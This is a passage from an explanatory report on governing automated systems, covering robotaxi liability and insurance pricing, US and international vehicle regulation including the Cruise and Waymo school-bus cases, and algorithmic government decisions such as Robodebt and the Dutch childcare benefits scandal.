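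The case for strict liability is clearer on delay and proof. The cyclist can collect from a British or German insurer while the companies argue about the software. Some disputes remain. If she had swerved to avoid the taxi and fallen without touching it, for example, she would still have to prove that the car caused the accident.

A trial over fault can bring out why a machine caused harm. In *Benavides*, for example, the jury examined internal evidence about how Tesla designed and sold Autopilot. Under strict liability, an insurer may pay without anyone finding out what caused the crash. The cause could emerge if the insurer later makes a claim against the manufacturer, but the two companies can settle in private, and a company that makes, runs and insures its own taxis has no one else to sue. Fault-based claims often end in confidential settlements too, so neither system can replace a public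 investigation.

Strict operator liability is the better rule for people outside the vehicle, who did not choose the risk and are the least able to prove what went wrong in the software. A fault or defect rule makes more sense between an operator and its suppliers, because both have the expertise to argue about the software and can agree beforehand how to share the cost.

### How an insurer prices a new city

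Whichever liability rule applies, an insurer has to estimate how many crashes it will pay for. Insurers usually set a driver's premium using years of claims by similar drivers. A robotaxi fleet that enters a new city has no claims record there, and its next software update may suddenly change the risk.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, works through the problem with 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles, from June 2025 to April 2026. The traditional method, credibility theory, blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities:

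*blended rate* = *Z* × *city's own rate* + (1 − *Z*) × *overall average*

The weight *Z* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of miles driven in the city. The overall average was 5.59 crashes per million miles, including many minor ones.

| City | Million miles | Own rate | *Z* | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
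| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's rate is by far the highest, but it counts for only 12% of the estimate because the cars had driven so little there.

In a new city, *Z* is zero, so the traditional method gives the overall average. Jang instead gives more weight to data from cities that resemble the new one. A small neural network compares roads, intersections, population and past crashes, and rates Boston as similar to San Francisco, and Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix. The model predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.28. If the first million miles in Boston had no crashes, the estimate would fall to 0.55, while three crashes would raise it to 2.19.

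The median crash rates predicted for Boston (1.18), Denver (0.98) and Miami (0.68) look much too low. All three are below the lowest rate in any city where Waymo had driven, probably because they assume an average software version. In the fitted model, the version that covered most of the miles had about six times the crash rate of an average one, and multiplying Denver's figure by six brings it close to the observed average. An insurer that used the published medians without this correction would charge far too little.

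Using data from similar cities has not yet been shown to improve crash predictions, although the idea is sensible in principle. Jang tested the model by hiding each of four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Allowing crash rates to differ between cities worked far better than giving every city the same rate, but knowing which cities were alike did not improve the predictions. Jang estimates that about twelve cities would be enough to detect an advantage from using similarity. Waymo already serves more than twelve, although its newer cities have short records.

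The next step is to estimate how much crashes will cost. Jang cites the Swiss Re study, which counted nine property claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. At those rates, a fleet driving 10 million miles a year would have about 3.6 property claims and 0.8 injury claims. If property claims average $10,000 and injury claims average $200,000, the expected cost is about $194,000 a year, or 2 cents a mile. But two injury claims are very few to base a price on, and the true injury claim rate could plausibly be more than three times higher.

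An insurer must also charge for the risk of disasters that cost far more than the average. A faulty update could cause the same crash in several cities before anyone stopped the fleet. One award as large as Tesla's $42.6 million share in *Benavides* would use up more than 200 years of the expected bill. Insurers can cap what they pay for each accident, pass part of the risk to other insurers, or raise the price when the software changes. If they also ask to see test results before each release, the premium gives the company an early financial reason to fix a weakness in driving near cycle lanes.

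## How regulators approve, watch and recall

Only a public authority can order a dangerous fleet off the road, although an insurer can make it expensive to run. Authorities differ most in when they first examine the driving software. In Britain, the European Union and China, officials approve an automated vehicle before it enters service. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, investigates if it suspects a defect.

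### Approval and self-certification

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment, but no federal standard covers how an automated driving system (ADS) drives. Waymo added its sensors and computers to Jaguar cars built to these standards, so no federal official had to examine the software before the cars carried passengers. Some states, including California, require a permit.

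| Authority | What officials see before use | What they see afterwards | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety principles, and the name of the company that will answer for it | Data the company must supply, and whatever inspectors find | Self-driving by an authorised vehicle, or an operator's service |
| EU approval authorities | Documents, audits and test results for a vehicle type | Reports from the manufacturer | Sales of that type |
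| Chinese ministries and cities | Test results, at each stage from supervised trials to paid driverless rides | Operating data and incident reports | A model's approval or a company's city permit |
| NHTSA | Nothing about the driving software, unless the company needs an exemption | Crash reports, complaints and answers to its questions | Use of a defective system, through a recall |
| California | An application and a testing record | Crash reports, mileage and traffic notices | A company's operation in the state, or part of it |

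To get approval, a company must produce its safety evidence before anyone is exposed to the vehicle. But an approval covers the version officials examined, and robotaxi companies release new software throughout the year. Unless officials also review important updates, approval protects the public mainly from faults present at the start.

Authorities can limit the public's exposure to automated vehicles while evidence of their safety is thin. European rules have generally capped fully automated vehicles at 1,500 registrations a year for each type, according to an amendment on the Norwegian legal site Europalov. The amendment describes large-scale deployment as possible now and lists automated valet parking as one use that is ready for it. China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, one for certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometres an hour and the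 other for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It held two votes because its members belong to two different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and supported the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, once one country approves a vehicle, its manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted for the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

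The rules for the 1958 group were not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation should take effect in late January 2027, which matches the drafting group secretary's forecast to the news agency AFP. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a start date about a month after the vote, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows.

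Manufacturers must meet five main requirements:

- a safety management system, with regular audits, that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its use
- a safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, including evidence that the simulation is credible
- monitoring after release, with reports to the authorities
- a recorder on each vehicle that stores safety data in a standard format

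The text also lists in general terms what a vehicle must do. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

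That choice suits open environments, since no list of tests could cover everything a car will encounter on a street. But the result also depends heavily on the officials who read the safety case. At the January session, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities applied to countries that merely receive an approved vehicle. Britain's delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. Mutual recognition therefore spares manufacturers dozens of repeat reviews, but it also means that a vehicle poorly reviewed in one country can go on sale in many others.

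The American vote does not change American law. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, partly because US law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. China's delegate said in January that her country's regulation would use the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

### Cars without a steering wheel

Self-certification is harder to apply to a car with no controls for a human. Some federal standards were written for cars with a brake pedal and mirrors for a driver. A manufacturer can argue that its design complies anyway, or apply for an exemption.

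In 2022 Zoox certified that its robotaxi, a carriage with facing seats and no steering wheel, met all the federal standards. NHTSA began examining the basis for that certification the next year. In August 2025 the agency gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads and closed its inquiry, and Zoox agreed to remove or cover statements that the vehicle complied. To charge passengers, Zoox needed a broader kind of exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

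In September 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. An approval system would have required officials to decide whether the car complied before Tesla could sell it or put it into service. Under self-certification, officials check compliance afterwards, when a company may already have built a production line and a fleet. A wrong certification then costs the company more to correct, and the agency has a stronger reason to seek a compromise.

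Neither inquiry covers how well the car drives. A robotaxi could meet every federal equipment standard and still run red lights. An exemption gives NHTSA more influence over driving because the agency can attach conditions, such as extra reporting. The present rules therefore give federal officials more control over a robotaxi that needs an exemption because it lacks pedals than over one with pedals, even if the one with pedals drives more recklessly.

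### The crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. At first, they had one day to report the most serious crashes. They also had to send monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, including those that only scraped a bumper.

The agency relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they can leave out a crash that caused less than $1,000 of property damage and meets none of the other criteria. For Level 2 systems, a vehicle being towed away is no longer enough to make a crash reportable. The changes removed many trivial reports, but they also mean that crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. A fall in reported crashes after that date may come from the new definition rather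 than from better driving.

A crash in Santa Monica shows how the order works when a company cooperates. On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). Investigators then opened an inquiry.

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the federal database alone. NHTSA can demand mileage once it investigates a company, but the figures would be more useful earlier, when it is deciding which companies to investigate. California already collects mileage figures and Waymo publishes its own, so fear of revealing commercial plans is a weak reason for companies to withhold a quarterly total.

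The order also depends on the company to describe the crash truthfully.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

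Cruise staff met officials from the city, the state and NHTSA the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. The staff at the meetings played, or tried to play, a video but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it. The firm found no intention to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the original collision.

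Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the second movement from another agency, and it obtained the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the complete video at the first meeting. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

| Consequence | Date |
|---|---|
| California suspends Cruise's driverless permits | October 2023 |
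| Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and its chief executive resigns | November 2023 |
| California's utilities commission fines Cruise $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA fines Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports | September 2024 |
| Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | November 2024 |
| General Motors stops funding the robotaxi service | December 2024 |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer operate driverless cars in the city where it had built its business.

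The release of the facts within two weeks does not show that the system worked. Another agency had noticed what California's officials had missed, and the victim's injuries and the city's interest kept attention on the crash. An omission about a less serious crash could easily go unnoticed. The recorder in the UN regulation would help, since investigators could read the car's movements without relying on the company's summary, but somebody must still decide to request the data. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage, which the agency needed to interpret the reports. The agency began to receive that figure routinely only after a company had broken the reporting rules.

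### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Beginning in September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses without hitting anyone. The crash-reporting order covers collisions, so it did not require Waymo to report these events.

On 17 October, NHTSA opened an inquiry after learning from a media report about a single incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and along its other side. The investigators noted that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

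Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including buses. In a software release dated 20 August, the company changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem until Waymo changed a different part of the software. Officials who had approved the July version would have had to test the August one as well to find the fault.

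The company's engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October an internal committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The fix reached the cars between 5 and 17 November.

Meanwhile, the Austin Independent School District in Texas had been collecting evidence, much of it from cameras on its buses. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that it had updated the software. Some cars did not receive the update until 17 November, which weakens those five as evidence against it.

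The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo kept its cars running. It believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

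School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of illegal passes of school buses that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. That may explain why Waymo thought a shutdown disproportionate, but it does not excuse Waymo's violations, because there are far more human drivers than Waymos and a careful driver stops for every school bus.

On 3 December NHTSA sent the company *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. NHTSA (2025) asked for video of every incident, an explanation of each decision the software made, internal analyses, and details of the role remote assistance played. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is a better denominator than mileage for calculating the rate of this fault. A company that does not answer fully risks penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. These powers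 let NHTSA obtain much more information than an approval authority would ordinarily need, but only after it has found a reason to ask.

Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour. Every car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put the fault and its cause on the public record and committed the company to a remedy that NHTSA could later judge.

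The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by 20 January 2026, according to School Transportation News. In the 12 January case, a remote assistant had responded incorrectly to an automated query from a car about a bus. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB. The November fix dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus, so it could not prevent a violation that began with a remote assistant's error.

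On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query assesses whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo completed the remedy. The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the first one failed.

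Most of the incidents came after the software fix, but that is weak evidence that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, whereas the period afterwards could include several months of school. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the next 30 weeks of term, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly number would have fallen by almost two-thirds. The fleet was also growing, which could have raised the later count. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the weekly rate. The same article quotes Waymo as having received no citations since March. If that is right, a later change may have worked, although violations can go unnoticed or uncited.

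The incidents show that the November fix was incomplete. Waymo repaired the cause it had found, but the public needed the cars to stop for school buses in every case. The construction-zone recall of June 2026 had a similar outcome. A regulator could define a remedy by its result, such as no more than one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters, and require the company to report its encounters until it had shown that it met this limit. NHTSA would then have known within months whether the fix was good enough. Instead, almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the query.

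### NHTSA's capacity and its new rules

NHTSA's staff shrank by more than a quarter in the first half of 2025, from about 770 people to 555, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. In February, layoffs removed about three of the roughly seven people in an office working on vehicle automation.

There is no way to tell whether the cuts delayed the school-bus inquiry. But an investigator must watch the videos, check the company's explanation and understand software that changes every few weeks. Within about a year, Waymo alone gave the agency cases involving a school-bus fault, flooded roads, construction zones and a struck child. A system that relies on investigation after release needs more investigators as fleets grow. Self-certification saves money because it needs few officials before release, but much of that saving disappears if the agency investigates properly afterwards.

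The agency is also writing rules. In September 2025 it announced changes to the standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and lighting, which assume a human driver. It also plans to test "behavioral competencies", driving abilities such as giving way to a fire engine or stopping for a school bus. These tests could satisfy the American requirement for objective standards, which a safety case cannot easily do.

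Developers may tune their software to a published test, so officials would need to vary the details, as DARPA did by keeping its surprises secret from the teams. They would also need to repeat the tests after important updates. Even a small set of school-bus tests on the August 2025 release might have exposed Waymo's fault early in the school term. Such tests would work best alongside a safety case, since they can catch failures at well-known tasks but the developer would still need to search for other failures.

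### Federal, state and city powers

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles while the states regulated drivers, but an ADS is both. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which the law firm Sidley describes as an attempt to expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. An early draft would also have raised the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year.

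The case for uniform rules on the vehicle itself is strong. Waymo runs much the same software everywhere, and a truck that drives from Texas to Arizona cannot change its braking rules at each border. Fifty states would struggle to hire enough people who can assess a neural network or a safety case. A federal recall also corrects a fault in every city, including those where it has not yet appeared.

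States and cities have been quicker than federal regulators to notice problems and, where they have the power, to stop them. A school district documented the bus violations in far more detail than the news report that prompted the federal inquiry. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, before the company had a permanent fix for its lane-closure failures. Texas law has prevented cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so Austin's officials could issue citations and send letters but could not make Waymo keep its cars away during school hours. Since May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless commercial services, and the state can suspend that authorisation.

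Local power also has drawbacks. Austin's schools demanded shutdowns totalling more than eight hours a day, which would have stopped many harmless journeys to prevent one or two violations a week. Keeping the cars off streets with bus stops during those hours would have been more proportionate. A city council could also use safety as a pretext for protecting local taxi drivers.

The companies' complaint about a patchwork of rules is much weaker when it concerns where and when cars operate. Waymo already sets different limits for different cities and changes them when it rains, so it could follow a city's restriction around schools without designing a different car. Congress could reserve the vehicle's design and safety case for federal officials while letting states suspend a service or restrict its hours and streets, subject to a quick appeal. If Congress removed these state powers before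 NHTSA had a driving standard and enough staff to enforce it, the next school district with bus videos showing a problem would have no state or local official who could act on them.

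## When AI informs or makes government decisions

Public authorities regulate automated systems, but they also use them on citizens. An agency's software can stop a family's benefits or issue a repayment demand, and the family may not know that software was involved. Such a demand carries legal force, so it stands until it is overturned.

How much harm a fault can do depends largely on the software's role in the decision.

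| Role of the software | Example | Who decides on paper | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a politician | A chatbot summarises the arguments about a new tax | The minister, and often parliament | A bad policy may affect everyone, but opponents can attack it before it takes effect |
| Ranking cases for an official | A model scores benefit claims by their risk of error | The official who examines the claim | Officials investigate the wrong people |
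| Deciding about a citizen | A program calculates a debt and sends the demand | The agency, though nobody looks at the case | The citizen has to disprove the result |

### When advice becomes a decision

MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics, remained advisory because physicians could judge its recommendations and ignore them. An official can do the same with a risk score only if she has time to examine the case, enough knowledge to tell when the score is wrong, and the authority to override it.

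In 2014 Poland's labour offices began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the program's choice, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil-rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks said they had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction or thought the computer was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

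Lack of time can produce this result even if the official is sceptical. Suppose she must close 40 cases in an eight-hour day. Accepting a score takes 6 minutes, but rejecting one takes 40, because she has to collect documents and write a justification. She can then reject at most seven scores a day. If ten are wrong, she will have to accept at least three of them, even if she recognises all ten errors.

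The office's rules may also make it safer for her to agree with the score. If supervisors review only the cases in which she departs from it, they will never ask her to explain a wrong score that she accepted.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and removed the official from most cases. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to recover benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

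Robodebt used no machine learning. The system compared the earnings people had reported with the annual earnings their employers had declared to the tax office. If the figures differed, it prompted the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights of the period, often a whole year, and recalculated the benefit from those averages. The law, however, based the benefit on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

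Someone might earn $26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then leave work to study and claim a benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The system divides $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned $1,000 in each fortnight on the benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

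| Per fortnight, January to June | What happened | What the system calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $5,850, and the department's 10% penalty raises it to $6,435. The student owes nothing, since her reports differ from the employer's total only because she had no reason to report earnings before she claimed the benefit. An expert who examined averaging for the royal commission explained in Austaxpolicy that the method is particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

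Before Robodebt, a discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. After its full launch in September 2016, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance section's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

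Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect the system would average the income of many people who never saw or understood the letter. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

Lawyers and tribunal members recognised the error. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The March 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions,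 so other people with the same problem could not cite them. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was unlawful, but the department that commissioned it never had it completed.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that this method could not establish a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

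### Who answered for it

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that the Robodebt scheme affected about 450,000 people and cost the government more than $2.4 billion. The judge who approved the settlement thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices.

The settlement provides $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each. The government had already paid about $112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Claimants who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after some of the debts.

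In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, whom the commission named, committed 25 of the breaches between them. Campbell had allowed averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. Leon had told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Neither was penalised, because the law does not allow sanctions against people who have left the service. The commission's advisers recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for four public servants still employed, but one retired before being penalised.

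The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers six people the royal commission referred for investigation. It concludes that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It also concludes that the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct. They include Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as a minister. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

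People chose Robodebt's rule, and investigators could later establish who had known about its legal problems, so the scheme did not leave a responsibility gap. But officials had misled the Ombudsman, and ministers used the Ombudsman's favourable 2017 report to defend the scheme. Correcting the record took a royal commission with access to internal documents, and the strongest findings against individuals came between five and seven years after income averaging stopped.

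### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials used a machine-learning model to choose whom to investigate. The government covers part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for the poorest families. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate.

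Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. The model also changed its calculations as it learned from experience. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why a score was high, so they could not tell whether it reflected a suspicious invoice or only the applicant's nationality.

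The tax authorities suspended payments as soon as the model flagged a family, before an official had found anything wrong. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and that a model flags half of the fraudulent ones and only 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,000 fraudulent applications and 4,900 honest ones, so 83% of the flagged families would have done nothing wrong. Quickly checking the flagged applications would mostly take up officials' time, but suspending payments could leave 4,900 honest families unable to pay for childcare.

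The results of checks can also appear to confirm the bias of a model of this kind. Suppose 10% of applications contain a mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality, and officials check 2,000 of 10,000 foreign applicants but 500 of 10,000 Dutch ones. They will find 200 mistakes among the foreigners and 50 among the Dutch. If the model treats unchecked applications as correct, it will rate foreigners as four times as likely to make a mistake.

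Much of the harm came from what officials did next. They could reclaim all the benefits a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late contribution. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and no longer let the parent repay in instalments. The fraud unit had to recover enough money to cover its own costs. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but families with minor errors would still have faced ruin.

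Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of 2025, officials had assessed more than 69,000 requests for redress, according to a government letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette. Each parent they recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. In the redress scheme's rapid first check, officials wrongly turned away 14,805 parents whom they later recognised as victims after a full assessment, according to a ministerial answer published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament.

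The use of such models is still controversial. NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) includes a May report that a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Experiments on officials

Both scandals suggest that people trust computers too much, a tendency called automation bias, but experiments give this explanation only limited support.

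In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands that tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other information that cast doubt on it. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group did not follow the prediction more often than the second in any of the experiments. The first two studied 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third studied 1,345 civil servants.

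The second study also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the study could not test it.

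These results suggest that people do not generally prefer advice from machines to advice from experts. People could still trust both too much. The experiments did not test for this, because they compared the two sources of advice with each other and not with receiving no advice.

Later work also points to the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but not similarly better at accepting correct advice. The finding matters for any agency that adds a human reviewer, although cadets are not benefits officials. Suppose a program gets 900 of 1,000 cases right.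 A reviewer who corrects half of its 100 errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct results removes 50 errors and adds 90.

A reviewer may also fail to correct a biased program. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment with 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow recommendations from a program that discriminated as from one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern of bias that appears only across hundreds of applicants.

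The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault made a risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They had other information about the families and could act on it, unlike the Dutch officials who saw only that a score was high.

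The same paper cites research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase reliance on decision aids. *Computer Says No* (2021) adds that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly. Participants in most experiments have time to think and no supervisor to fear, so the results may understate how often officials defer to these aids at work. The research also suggests that an agency will gain more by changing caseloads and rules than by warning staff about automation bias.

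### Advice to politicians

Politicians have more freedom to ignore software than benefits officials do, and several have begun to use it openly. The most publicised case is Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as a "minister" for public procurement. Albania's state information-technology agency developed Diella with Microsoft, and it started in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and rid the tenders of corruption.

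The title was mostly symbolic. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he is politically accountable for it. The government gave few details of how the software would judge bids or who would check its judgements. That December, Albanian authorities put the head and deputy head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest in an investigation of suspected tender-rigging. Even when software judges the bids, the people who write the tender criteria or choose the data can still take bribes.

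Ulf Kristersson used chatbots less formally as Sweden's prime minister. In August 2025 he told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, for instance on how others had handled a problem. His office said he did not give them sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson still signed his own decisions and was accountable to parliament for them, but neither parliament nor the public could see how the chatbots had influenced him.

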